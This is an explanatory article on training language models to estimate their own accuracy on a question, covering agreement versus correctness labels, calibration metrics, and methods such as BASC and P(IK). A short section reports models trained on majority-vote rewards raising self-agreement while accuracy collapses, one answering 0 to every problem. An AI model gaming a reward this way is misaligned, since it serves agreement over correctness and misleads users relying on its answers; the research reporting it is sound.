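# Training language models to predict their own marginal accuracy without repeated sampling

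## What is a model's marginal accuracy, and why predict it instead of sampling?

A large language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution. Given the same question twice, it can write two different reasoning traces (the text it produces while working towards a final answer) and reach different answers. For many questions, then, the model is correct only some of the time. Its marginal accuracy on a question is the probability that a freshly sampled run ends in a correct answer.

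The obvious way to find that rate is to run the model many times and count the correct answers. This is slow and expensive, and it requires already having the right answer, so since at least 2022 researchers have trained predictors that estimate the rate without repeated runs. Names for the rate vary. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, called their estimate of it P(IK), for "Probability that I Know". *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses the same label for the share of 20 sampled answers that match the correct one. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call it expected accuracy.

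### Ten runs of one question

Suppose a model is asked for the remainder when 7 to the power 100 is divided by 13, which is 9. It answers ten times, and its final answers are 9, 9, 3, 9, 9, 1, 9, 3, 9, 9. Seven of the ten are correct, so the estimate of its marginal accuracy on this question is 0.7.

Zhao, Tsang and colleagues (2026), in *Dist2ill*, write the probability of a final answer y to a question x as an average over reasoning traces z:

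p(y | x) = E over z ~ p(z | x) of [ p(y | z, x) ]

In other words, p(y | x) is the probability that a trace leads to y, averaged over all the traces the model might write and weighted by how likely it is to write each one. Statisticians call this marginalizing over z, hence "marginal". Marginal accuracy is p(y | x) when y is the correct answer. Suppose 60% of the model's traces use Fermat's little theorem (a shortcut for large powers) and reach the correct answer, 9, 90% of the time, while the other 40% multiply the powers out by hand and reach 9 40% of the time. The marginal accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7. Nobody can list every trace of a real model, so Zhao and colleagues sample N traces, merge answers that differ only in wording, and calculate the share that end in y.

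Marginal accuracy is specific to a model and its sampling settings. Yang and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random the samples are, and found that average accuracy over a whole dataset barely changed. On the trivia set TriviaQA, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct averaged 0.488 at its recommended temperature and 0.496 at a quarter of it. The ranking of individual questions by accuracy was sometimes less stable. For gpt-oss-20b on the school arithmetic set GSM8K, the rank correlation between accuracies before and after halving the temperature was only 0.67, though most accuracies were so close to 1 that the changes were tiny.

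### When a model repeats a wrong answer

The agreement rate, also called self-consistency, is the share of sampled runs whose final answer matches a given answer, usually the most common one. Computing it takes no answer key, which is why people so often use it in place of accuracy. The two rates can come apart badly:

| Question | Correct answer | Final answers in ten runs | Share correct | Agreement rate of the most common answer |
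|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 (seven times), 3 (twice), 1 (once) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 15 | 12 (eight times), 15 (once), 10 (once) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| C | 8 | 6 (ten times) | 0.0 | 1.0 |

If the most common answer is right, the agreement rate equals the share of runs that are correct. If it is wrong, that share is at most one minus the agreement rate, so the model's maximum possible accuracy falls as agreement rises.

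Questions like B and C are common on hard material. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 samples per question from gpt-4.1, an OpenAI model released in April 2025, on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. In 77% of cases at least 80% of the samples agreed, and in 48% of those cases the agreed answer was wrong. One weakness is that the samples came from students on a graduate course who wrote their own prompts and did not log the model version. Ding reran 48 of the questions with a logged version and got similar results, with a mean agreement of 0.89 and a majority answer that was right 48% of the time.

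*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3 on five benchmarks, using the same weights with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a competition mathematics benchmark, that probability rose from 0.379 to 0.509. Reasoning also reduced the average share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 0.369 to 0.136. A reasoning model therefore fails on fewer questions, but when it does fail, disagreement between its samples is a less reliable warning.

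### Confidence in a question and confidence in an answer

Query-level confidence estimates marginal accuracy, which is the probability that the model answers a question correctly on a random run. Response-level confidence estimates the probability that a particular answer the model has already written is correct. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) writes these as P(correct | x) and P(correct | x, z, ŷ), where ŷ is the answer that the trace z produced.

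In the remainder example, the query-level figure is 0.7. Someone who sees Fermat's little theorem in a run should raise their estimate to 0.9, and someone who sees multiplication by hand should lower theirs to 0.4. The average of these two estimates, weighted by how often each method is used, is 0.7.

Deciding whether to show a user a particular answer requires an estimate of whether that answer is correct. Choosing which model should receive a question, or how many attempts to make, happens before any answer exists, so it requires the model's marginal accuracy on the question, p. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so an accuracy of 0.7 gives a 0.91 chance of success with two attempts. Yang and colleagues tested this formula with the exact correctness of a single sampled answer in place of p. With this substitution, one unlucky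 wrong answer makes the predicted chance of success zero for any number of attempts. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the mean squared error was 0.054 at one attempt and 0.154 at 64, whereas marginal accuracies measured by sampling gave errors of 0.0005 or less throughout.

### One score with two targets

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between a predicted probability and its target; lower is better. If a predictor gives 0.8 to an answer that is right and 0.6 to one that is wrong, its score is (0.2² + 0.6²) / 2 = 0.20. The target there is the outcome, 1 or 0. It can equally be the marginal accuracy of the question, and Yang and colleagues prove a simple relation between the two versions:

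expected response-level Brier score = query-level Brier score + variance of correctness

For a single question with marginal accuracy μ and prediction s this reads

μ(1 − s)² + (1 − μ)s² = (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

and both sides multiply out to s² − 2sμ + μ. Put μ at 0.7. A prediction of 0.7 scores 0 against the marginal accuracy, and against single outcomes it scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A prediction of 0.9 scores 0.04 and 0.25. The difference is 0.21 both times, because μ(1 − μ) does not depend on the prediction.

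A perfect query-level predictor can thus have a Brier score of 0.21, so Brier scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same target. In expectation, both targets rank query-level predictors in the same order, but on finite data the random noise in single outcomes can change that order. Yang and colleagues simulated how often this happens. In six of 21 pairings of model and dataset, scoring on single responses could change which of three estimators scored best. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, it did so in 12.3% of trials.

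The relation holds only if s stays the same whichever answer the model gives. A predictor that reads the answer can change s depending on the answer, so it can score below 0.21.

### Is the ideal response-level confidence always 0 or 1?

Yang and colleagues take the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome of a sampled answer, set its derivative to zero, and conclude that the best confidence is the outcome itself, which is 1 or 0. The algebra is correct, but they minimize the error with the outcome already known, so their result describes a predictor that can already tell whether the answer is right.

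Any other predictor has only partial information. A classical result, shown by Tasche (2021) in *Calibrating sufficiently*, is that the best estimate under squared error is then the probability of the event given that information. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, use this probability to split the Brier score into terms. If Q is the probability of a correct answer given the information, one term is the average of Q(1 − Q). A better predictor using the same information cannot reduce this term, which is zero only when the information determines the outcome. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, likewise define the ideal target as the probability that a response is correct, given the question and the response.

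An arithmetic question and a written answer together determine whether the answer is correct, so strictly speaking, even this conditional probability would be 0 or 1. It becomes a fraction because a real predictor extracts only part of the information in the text. For example, a small classifier does not redo the modular arithmetic.

The remainder example shows how pushing confidence to 0 or 1 can worsen a predictor's score. Suppose a predictor can detect only which method a trace used. Its best outputs are 0.9 for theorem traces and 0.4 for the others, which give a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.15. If we round these outputs to the supposed ideal of 1 and 0, the predictor is wrong on a tenth of the theorem traces and four tenths of the others, and its score rises to 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.22. That is worse than the 0.21 it would get by ignoring the answer and always predicting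 0.7. Even without the 0-or-1 claim, the two kinds of confidence are still distinct because they condition on different information.

### What sampling costs

Estimating a marginal accuracy μ from n independent runs gives a standard error of √(μ(1 − μ)/n). Published values of n vary widely. At the low end, *Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2026) uses ten samples per question to estimate the uncertainty of models that take audio input.

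| Samples per question | Standard error at a marginal accuracy of 0.7 | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.145 | Kuan and colleagues |
| 20 | 0.102 | *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* |
| 30 | 0.084 | Kadavath and colleagues |
| 50 | 0.065 | Ding |
| 100 | 0.046 | Yang and colleagues |

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of marginal accuracy. A true rate of 0.7 will quite often give an estimate of 0.5 or 0.9, and if a question's marginal accuracy is 0.9, the model will get all ten right about 35% of the time. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. By the normal approximation, estimating a rate near 0.7 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 320 samples.

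Noise in the measured rate also raises the expected Brier score. When the target is an average of k runs, the increase is μ(1 − μ)/k. When μ = 0.7, this is 0.21 for one run, as before, 0.021 for ten, and 0.0021 for a hundred. Yang and colleagues show that one can subtract an estimate of this term without changing the ranking of methods, because the correction depends only on the labels.

Each of these samples is a full generation, including the reasoning trace. Althoubi allowed up to 32,768 tokens per run, so a hundred runs on one question could use nearly 3.3 million tokens. Yang and colleagues needed up to 24 hours per dataset on a single GPU, and they turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode to save compute.

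Spending more on repeated sampling doesn't solve the other problem, which is that nobody has the answer key once a system is in use. Without it, sampling gives the agreement rate, not marginal accuracy. Yang and colleagues used agreement as a query-level estimate for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on GPQA and got Brier scores of 0.246, 0.225 and 0.208 with 5, 10 and 20 samples. Even 20 full generations per question barely beat picking a number between 0 and 1 at random, which scores 0.2125, because when the model's most common answer is wrong, extra samples only confirm that it is the most common.

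### Paying for the samples once

Amortization moves the repeated sampling from the time of use to training. Researchers run the model many times on each question in a set with known answers, and record the share of correct runs as a soft label, a training target between 0 and 1 (seven correct out of ten gives 0.7). They then train a predictor on these labels. This predictor, called an amortized estimator, estimates the model's accuracy on a new question without repeated sampling or an answer key.

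Training a model to predict its marginal accuracy saves computation only if the model then handles enough questions. The GSM8K training split that Yang and colleagues used has 7,473 questions, so sampling 100 answers to each takes 747,300 generations. A system that would otherwise draw 20 samples for every incoming question would save that many generations after roughly 37,400 questions. This assumes the incoming questions resemble the training ones.

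The term "single pass" has at least three meanings in papers on such estimators. Some predictors read only the question, before the model starts answering, and can use less compute than generating one token. Others read one finished answer, so they need one ordinary run and give a response-level estimate. Zhao and colleagues train a model to write several candidate solutions in one long generation, with a probability for each, which takes one call to the model but produces several solutions' worth of text.

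Many of these predictors are probes. At every token the model computes a hidden state, a vector of internal activations that has 4,096 entries in Qwen3-8B. A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained on these vectors while the model stays unchanged. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. For a single vector from Qwen3-8B, the probe has 4,097 learned parameters, while the model has about eight billion. The main alternative is stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, where the model writes the estimate as part of its text. This works without access to the model's internals, but the estimate can take hundreds of tokens if the model reasons about its chances first.

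### Measuring the estimates

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between each group's mean confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. Suppose ten answers receive 0.9 and seven are right, a gap of 0.2, and ten more receive 0.4 and four are right, a gap of zero. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1.

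A predictor can have a low ECE and still be useless. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado describe a population where half the items have a true probability of 0.9 and half 0.1. A predictor that always outputs 0.5 has an ECE of zero on this population, but it doesn't distinguish easy items from hard ones. The Brier score does penalize this predictor, which scores 0.25 against single outcomes, compared with 0.09 for the true probabilities.

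AUROC measures only how well confidence orders the cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct case receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.75. Dividing every confidence by ten would not change the AUROC, but it would ruin the calibration. AUROC also requires each outcome to be either right or wrong. Marginal accuracy is a fraction, so Yang and colleagues measure ordering with Spearman's rank correlation instead.

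If the raw scores rank questions well but their values are off, isotonic regression can correct the values by fitting the best non-decreasing curve from scores to probabilities. Suppose questions with raw scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 have measured accuracies of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8. Accuracy falls between the middle two questions even though the score rises, so the fit replaces both accuracies with their mean and returns 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. The curve can tie two scores but never reverse their order, so it cannot add discrimination that the raw scores lack. Fitting it also requires labelled questions, so using stated confidence with this correction is also a trained method.

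## Which labels should the predictor learn from?

Every question used to train an amortized estimator needs a label. The direct choice is the share of sampled runs that are correct, which requires an answer key. The agreement rate doesn't require one, but both usually take many runs per question. A single yes-or-no observation takes much less compute. It records whether one run was correct or, without an answer key, whether two runs gave the same answer.

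We can treat the answer shares from the earlier remainder question as exact probabilities of 0.7 for 9 (the correct answer), 0.2 for 3 and 0.1 for 1.

| Label | Runs per question | Answer key? | Value for the remainder question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | many | yes | 0.7 |
| Agreement rate of a given answer | many | no | 0.7 for 9, 0.2 for 3, 0.1 for 1 |
| One correctness outcome | 1 | yes | 1 with probability 0.7, otherwise 0 |
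| One agreement outcome | 2 | no | 1 with probability 0.54, otherwise 0 |

The 0.54 is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1², the chance that two independent runs give the same answer. A predictor that reads only the question and learns from agreement is therefore trained toward 0.54, although the marginal accuracy is 0.7. If the predictor also reads the answer, and that answer is 9, its target is 0.7, the chance that another run repeats 9. This target equals the marginal accuracy only because 9 is correct, and agreement labels don't show whether an answer is correct.

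### Why one noisy observation is enough

A single outcome is weak evidence of a question's marginal accuracy, because a question with a marginal accuracy of 0.7 still gets the label 0 three times in ten. But a predictor gives similar outputs to questions it represents similarly, so the noise in their labels averages out.

Suppose a predictor gives the same output s to a group of questions, and a fraction q of their labels are 1. Its average loss is

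squared loss: q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s², with derivative 2(s − q)

log loss: −q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s), with derivative (s − q) / (s(1 − s))

Both derivatives are zero at s = q, so under either loss the best output is the average label in the group (the conditional mean). The expected value of each correctness outcome is its question's marginal accuracy, so q approaches the group's average marginal accuracy as the group grows. The relation that Yang and colleagues proved between the two Brier scores leads to the same conclusion, because the scores differ by a term that doesn't depend on the prediction.

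A soft label gives the predictor the same target as separate 0/1 labels. The log loss for a soft label of 0.7 equals the average log loss over seven labels of 1 and three of 0. More runs per question make the label less noisy but don't change the target. A different loss can change it. For example, absolute error trains the predictor toward the median, so if three questions with accuracies of 0, 0.9 and 1 look identical to the predictor, its best output is 0.9, even though their mean accuracy is 0.63.

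If generations are the main cost, it is usually better to spend them on new questions. Let m be the mean accuracy in a group, v the variance of accuracy between its questions, k the runs per question and T the total number of runs. The variance of the estimated group mean is then

(m(1 − m) + (k − 1)v) / T

which is smallest at k = 1. Suppose half the questions have an accuracy of 0.9 and half 0.3, and the predictor cannot tell them apart. One run on each of 1,000 questions estimates the mean of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.015. Ten runs on each of 100 questions cost the same and give a standard error of 0.032, because they cover so few questions.

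*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) proved a similar result for human annotators. If the annotators are good enough, labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples repeatedly. Sampled correctness doesn't need this condition because its average is marginal accuracy by definition. However, labelling each question once is better only if there are more questions to label. *Understanding Uncertainty Sampling via Equivalent Loss* (2023) notes that repeated labels also reduce error. When questions with known answers are scarce, extra runs on the same questions are the only way left to reduce noise.

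### Learning from pairs of answers

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, apply the conditional-mean argument to agreement. Their method, Binary Agreement for Self-consistency Calibration (BASC), needs no answer key. In the basic version they use 400 questions from a dataset and proceed as follows:

1. The model answers each question once. This answer is the anchor.
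2. The model answers again independently, and a matching rule records 1 if the two final answers agree and 0 if they don't. In mathematics the answers must be identical. For other questions, a small language model checks that each answer implies the other.
3. On 200 of the questions, a logistic regression learns to predict the 1 or 0 from the hidden state at the anchor's last token. Its output is a raw score.
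4. On the other 200, the finished regression scores each anchor, and isotonic regression fits a curve from these scores to the recorded 1s and 0s.
5. In use, the model answers once, the regression scores the answer, and the curve converts the score to a confidence.

"Single pass" here means reading one finished answer, so BASC gives a response-level estimate.

Let S be the probability that a second run matches the anchor, B the recorded 1 or 0, and U any score calculated from the question and the anchor. The average of B for a given anchor is S, and therefore

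E[B | U] = E[S | U]

Among anchors with scores near 0.6, the share of matching pairs estimates the average agreement rate, even though nobody has measured any single anchor's rate.

The anchor doesn't count as a match for itself. If it did, an answer with an agreement rate of 0.7 would get an average label of (1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.85 from two runs. Comparing the anchor only with an independent second answer removes this bias.

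The isotonic step works on 1s and 0s just as it does on rates. For example, outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, in order of score, become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. A new answer takes the value of the nearest score in the fitting data. Separate questions are important for this step because the regression in step 3 has thousands of inputs and only 200 examples, so it can easily fit noise and become overconfident. When Zollo and colleagues trained the same regression on all 400 questions without the isotonic step, its calibration error was about twice as high.

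### A guarantee about agreement

BASC comes with a mathematical guarantee. If C is the final confidence and n the number of pairs used for the isotonic fit, the average gap between C and the true agreement rate at that confidence shrinks at least as fast as

n^(−1/6) × √(log n)

up to a constant. This holds for any score fixed beforehand, even one that is the same for every answer, as long as the questions in use come from the same distribution as those in the fit.

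The guarantee is of little practical use at the sample sizes in the experiments. At n = 200 the expression is about 0.95, and a calibration gap can never exceed 1. If the constant were 1, getting the bound below 0.1 would take more than ten billion pairs. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that the bound isn't tight at these sizes, so the evidence for BASC's accuracy has to come from the experiments.

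The guarantee also says nothing directly about correctness. Writing Z for whether the anchor is correct (1 or 0), Zollo and colleagues connect the two with an inequality:

|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Z − S | C]|

The left side is the calibration gap that users care about. The right side is the gap between confidence and agreement, which BASC reduces, plus the gap between agreement and correctness, which it cannot measure. Suppose answers with a confidence of 0.80 have an average agreement rate of 0.78, but only 65% are right. The terms on the right are 0.02 and 0.13, so the upper bound is 0.15, which in this example equals the actual calibration gap. More pairs can remove only the 0.02 gap between confidence and agreement.

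### Results on 36 pairs of model and dataset

Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on two mathematics datasets, and six of the nine on three datasets of science and general-knowledge questions. Each of the 36 model-dataset pairs had 1,000 questions, 400 for fitting and 600 for testing. All scores below are measured against correctness.

| Method | Answer key? | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
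|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | no | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | no | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| BASC, two responses per training question | no | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| BASC, five responses per training question | no | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
| Token probabilities with BASC's isotonic step | no | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| Agreement over 100 samples in use | no | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
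| BASC's two steps trained on correctness | yes | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

BASC reduces ECE from 0.197 to 0.083 with one generation at inference, slightly below the 0.090 from sampling 100 answers. Most of that improvement comes from recalibration. The average probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote reaches an ECE of 0.069 with the isotonic step alone. The learned score mainly helps by modestly improving the ordering of answers.

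A simple baseline is to always predict a model's average accuracy on a dataset, a, which gives a Brier score of a(1 − a). Averaged over the 36 accuracies that Zollo and colleagues list, that score is about 0.170. BASC's 0.162 is barely better, though the baseline needs an answer key to find a. Sampling 100 answers is far better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and BASC recovers only a small part of that advantage.

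Lacking an answer key hurts calibration less in mathematics than on the other questions. In mathematics, BASC's ECE is 0.046, against 0.038 with correctness labels. On the other questions, it is 0.119, against 0.064. Measuring agreement more precisely wouldn't close this larger gap, because agreement over 100 samples has an ECE of 0.144 on the same questions. Some of the gap may come from grading, since Zollo and colleagues used a looser text match for correctness than for agreement.

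BASC with 800 generations in total had a lower ECE than either of two regressors with 8,000. The regressors used the same hidden states but were trained on more precise labels. One learned each question's measured agreement rate and the other learned a version of it weighted by confidence, both from up to 20 responses per question.

This is weaker evidence for single observations than it looks, because the regressors had no isotonic step. When Zollo and colleagues gave the agreement-rate regressor the same isotonic step, BASC's logistic regression still ranked answers better with up to ten responses per question, but that result compares two ways of fitting the same responses. They also kept the number of training questions fixed, and as expected, more responses per question then improved BASC's AUROC, from 0.685 with two to 0.708 with five. They didn't test whether a fixed number of generations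 is better used on more questions or on more responses per question, which is the trade-off that the conditional-mean argument addresses.

### Does agreement match accuracy if we sample enough?

Agreement labels are useful only if agreement tracks correctness, at least on average. Zhao and colleagues tested this with eight models on 10,000 mathematics problems. They used the share of reasoning traces that reached a model's most common answer as the confidence in that answer, and measured expected calibration error (ECE) as the number of traces grew.

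| Model | ECE, 1 trace | 3 traces | 10 traces | 100 traces | Accuracy, 100 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.820 | 0.399 | 0.293 | 0.251 | 0.222 |
| Llama3-1B | 0.853 | 0.337 | 0.182 | 0.117 | 0.209 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.762 | 0.286 | 0.138 | 0.076 | 0.322 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.685 | 0.248 | 0.099 | 0.036 | 0.431 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.528 | 0.235 | 0.138 | 0.099 | 0.560 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.517 | 0.219 | 0.117 | 0.079 | 0.574 |
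| Qwen3-4B, reasoning mode off | 0.455 | 0.168 | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.663 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode off | 0.445 | 0.162 | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.672 |

They call this pattern Internal Alignment of Uncertainty. Much of the early improvement is an artifact of having few traces. With one trace, the most common answer always has a share of 1, so the ECE equals the error rate. With three, the share can only be a third, two thirds or 1, and chance agreement still inflates it. At 100 traces, the figures are more informative, and six of the eight models have an ECE below 0.10. Of the exceptions, Gemma-3-1B matters most for labels, because its ECE fell by less than 0.004 between 50 and 100 traces and more sampling would hardly reduce it.

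Even if the agreement rate were perfectly calibrated in this sense, it would measure confidence in the majority answer, not marginal accuracy. Suppose 80% of samples agree on each question in a group, and the agreed answer is right for 80% of the questions. The ECE is zero. But marginal accuracy is 0.8 on the questions where the agreed answer is right and at most 0.2 on the rest, so it averages at most 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The agreement rate of 0.8 therefore overestimates how often a random run succeeds.

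*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why agreement among samples should be calibrated in base models, which have learned only to predict text. Suppose that when 70% of a model's samples agree, the agreed answer is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from that answer would then improve the model's predictions of its training text. If the model can predict the distribution of its answers from the question, this correction is easy to learn, so training should already have made it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that calibration is equivalent to having no such improvement left, but it remains a conjecture that training finds these improvements.

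The theory predicts that calibration can fail in models trained with other objectives, or when a model can't predict its answer before reasoning. In more than 650 evaluations with 50 samples per question, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated. Many models with further training were overconfident. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below 1.

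These findings are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, whose models had further training and wrote out their reasoning but mostly had moderate calibration errors, because the theory doesn't imply that such models must be miscalibrated. But it does mean that for reasoning models, the main candidates for amortized estimators, there is no general reason to trust agreement labels without checking them on graded answers.

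### Wrong answers that the model keeps repeating

Agreement labels fail completely on questions like C in the earlier table. Every run gives the same wrong answer, so more samples don't correct the label. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls such answers self-consistent errors. It counts an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. Across Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models of 1 to 70 billion, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on two question-answering datasets, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Agreement may therefore miss a larger share of a better model's errors.

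Tan and colleagues then tested how well several methods separate right answers from each kind of error. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings, had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. It does poorly on self-consistent errors almost by definition, since the samples don't disagree. Probes trained on correctness labels from the same dataset reached 0.75 to 0.86 on these errors. The hidden states therefore contain some evidence that a repeated answer is wrong, and a probe can learn to use it from correctness labels. A probe trained on agreement labels would instead learn to treat these answers as certain.

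The labels are also weaker in less extreme cases. In all twelve of Ding's comparisons, higher agreement went with a higher chance that the majority was right, but the rank correlation never exceeded 0.6. Token probabilities are not a reliable substitute. Althoubi found that, with the same weights, a higher answer probability can predict a correct answer when reasoning is off and a wrong one when it is on. Isotonic regression could not correct such a reversal because it can flatten a score but not reverse its order.

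Regenerating part of a trace may give a better signal. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes an experiment by Iwase and colleagues, who cut reasoning traces short and had the model rewrite the rest. Correct traces led back to their original answer more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Within-question AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.80. The comparison needs both right and wrong runs on the same question, so it doesn't apply when every run is wrong.

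The share of correct answers has a blind spot of its own. It is zero both for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and for one that guesses differently each time. Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, argue that these are different states of confidence, and propose a label that separates them. With ten samples, of which a share c are correct and a share a decline to answer, and with H the entropy (spread) of the remaining answers, the label is

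0.25 × (1 − a) × (1 − H / log 10) if c = 0

c + 0.25 × (1 − c) × H / log 10 if c > 0

In the second case H also counts refusals as one kind of error. The shares of correct answers for questions A, B and C were 0.7, 0.1 and 0, and the labels are 0.72, 0.13 and 0.25. C has a higher label than B even though the model never gets C right. The labels may reasonably measure how strongly the model favours its answers, but they don't estimate marginal accuracy.

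Li and colleagues nevertheless got better calibration when they trained models to state this label as their confidence. For Llama-3-8B the ECE was 0.075, compared with 0.102 when they used the share of correct answers, and for Mistral-7B it was 0.078 rather than 0.148. Their reward was based on the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the label, plus a bonus for correct answers. Since the median minimises expected absolute error, the comparison doesn't show that the share of correct answers is a worse label under squared or log loss.

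### When training rewards agreement

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write answers that earn a reward. Some researchers without answer keys reward each answer that matches the majority of the model's samples, which trains the model to increase agreement instead of only measuring it. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that such a reward pushes the probability of the most common answer towards 1, whether or not it is right. Training on questions A and B would bring the agreement rate to 1 for both, but marginal accuracy would rise from 0.7 to 1 on A and fall from 0.1 to 0 on B.

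Experiments have produced this failure. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), prolonged training of this kind made agreement rise suddenly and accuracy on held-out questions collapse. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B gave 0 as its final answer to every problem after 846 training steps on science questions. On one chemistry question, its reasoning reached the correct answer, 68.4 grams, but its final answer was still 0. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on competition mathematics in *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement rose much faster with majority labels than with true labels, without a matching gain in accuracy.

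Training on majority votes doesn't always end this way, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) calls the question of when it works unsettled. But a predictor trained on agreement would not detect the failure. If a model always answers 0, every pair of its answers agrees, so BASC would assign every answer a confidence of 1. Its guarantee would still hold, with zero calibration error relative to agreement.

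Agreement can rise without accuracy rising, even when a model is trained with rewards based on verified answers, which give it no direct incentive to agree with itself. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) reports on two models trained with such rewards on medical calculations. Five models then answered questions using the trained models' reasoning. In both cases, the five models' answers agreed with each other more after the training, but their accuracy rose only with the reasoning from Llama-3.2-3B and stayed flat with that from a small DeepSeek model. This is agreement between models, so it is only indirect evidence about repeated runs of one model.

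A few hundred graded answers would protect against much of this. One could train the score on agreement and fit the isotonic curve to correctness labels, which take one run per question instead of two. If a model repeats wrong answers, the curve would then lower the confidence of high-scoring answers to their actual accuracy. But right and wrong answers with the same score would still get the same confidence, and telling them apart requires a score trained on correctness.

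## Can a model tell before answering whether it will succeed?

An estimate that depends only on the question takes the least computation, because the model can make it before writing any of its answer. Work on training such estimates goes back to 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried to train language models to predict which questions they would get right.

### The original P(IK) model

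In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, they took models of up to 52 billion parameters and added an output head, a small extra component that turns the hidden state at a token into a single number. They trained it on TriviaQA as follows:

1. The model answered each question 30 times at a temperature of 1. The prompt included ten other questions with their answers, so that the model would reply in a format that a string comparison could grade.
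2. Each sample became one training example. A question with 20 correct samples and 10 wrong ones entered the data as 20 copies labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know".
3. The head and the whole model learned from these examples under log loss, applied only at the question's last token.

After training, the model can produce P(IK) just by reading a question. The 30 copies are equivalent to one soft label of 2/3, so P(IK) estimates marginal accuracy. The training changed the whole model, so P(IK) isn't a probe. Kadavath and colleagues also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage, but dropped this when early experiments showed no major gains on unfamiliar tasks.

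On held-out TriviaQA questions, the 52-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151. It was also very well calibrated there, and the smallest models were less so. For these scores, a question counted as known if more than half of its sampled answers were correct, so the Brier score isn't comparable with later ones that use marginal accuracy as the target.

Training on four kinds of task together gave similar or better results on held-out questions of the same kinds:

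| Task | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.881 | 0.109 |

The name "Probability that I Know" is a little misleading. The researcher Owain Evans pointed out that a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 could succeed about three quarters of the time by picking numbers at random. Its marginal accuracy would be high even if it didn't know what a composite number was.

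### What happens when the question comes with help

The training questions came without source material, but P(IK) still changed when it was added. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. Across TriviaQA, adding the relevant article raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

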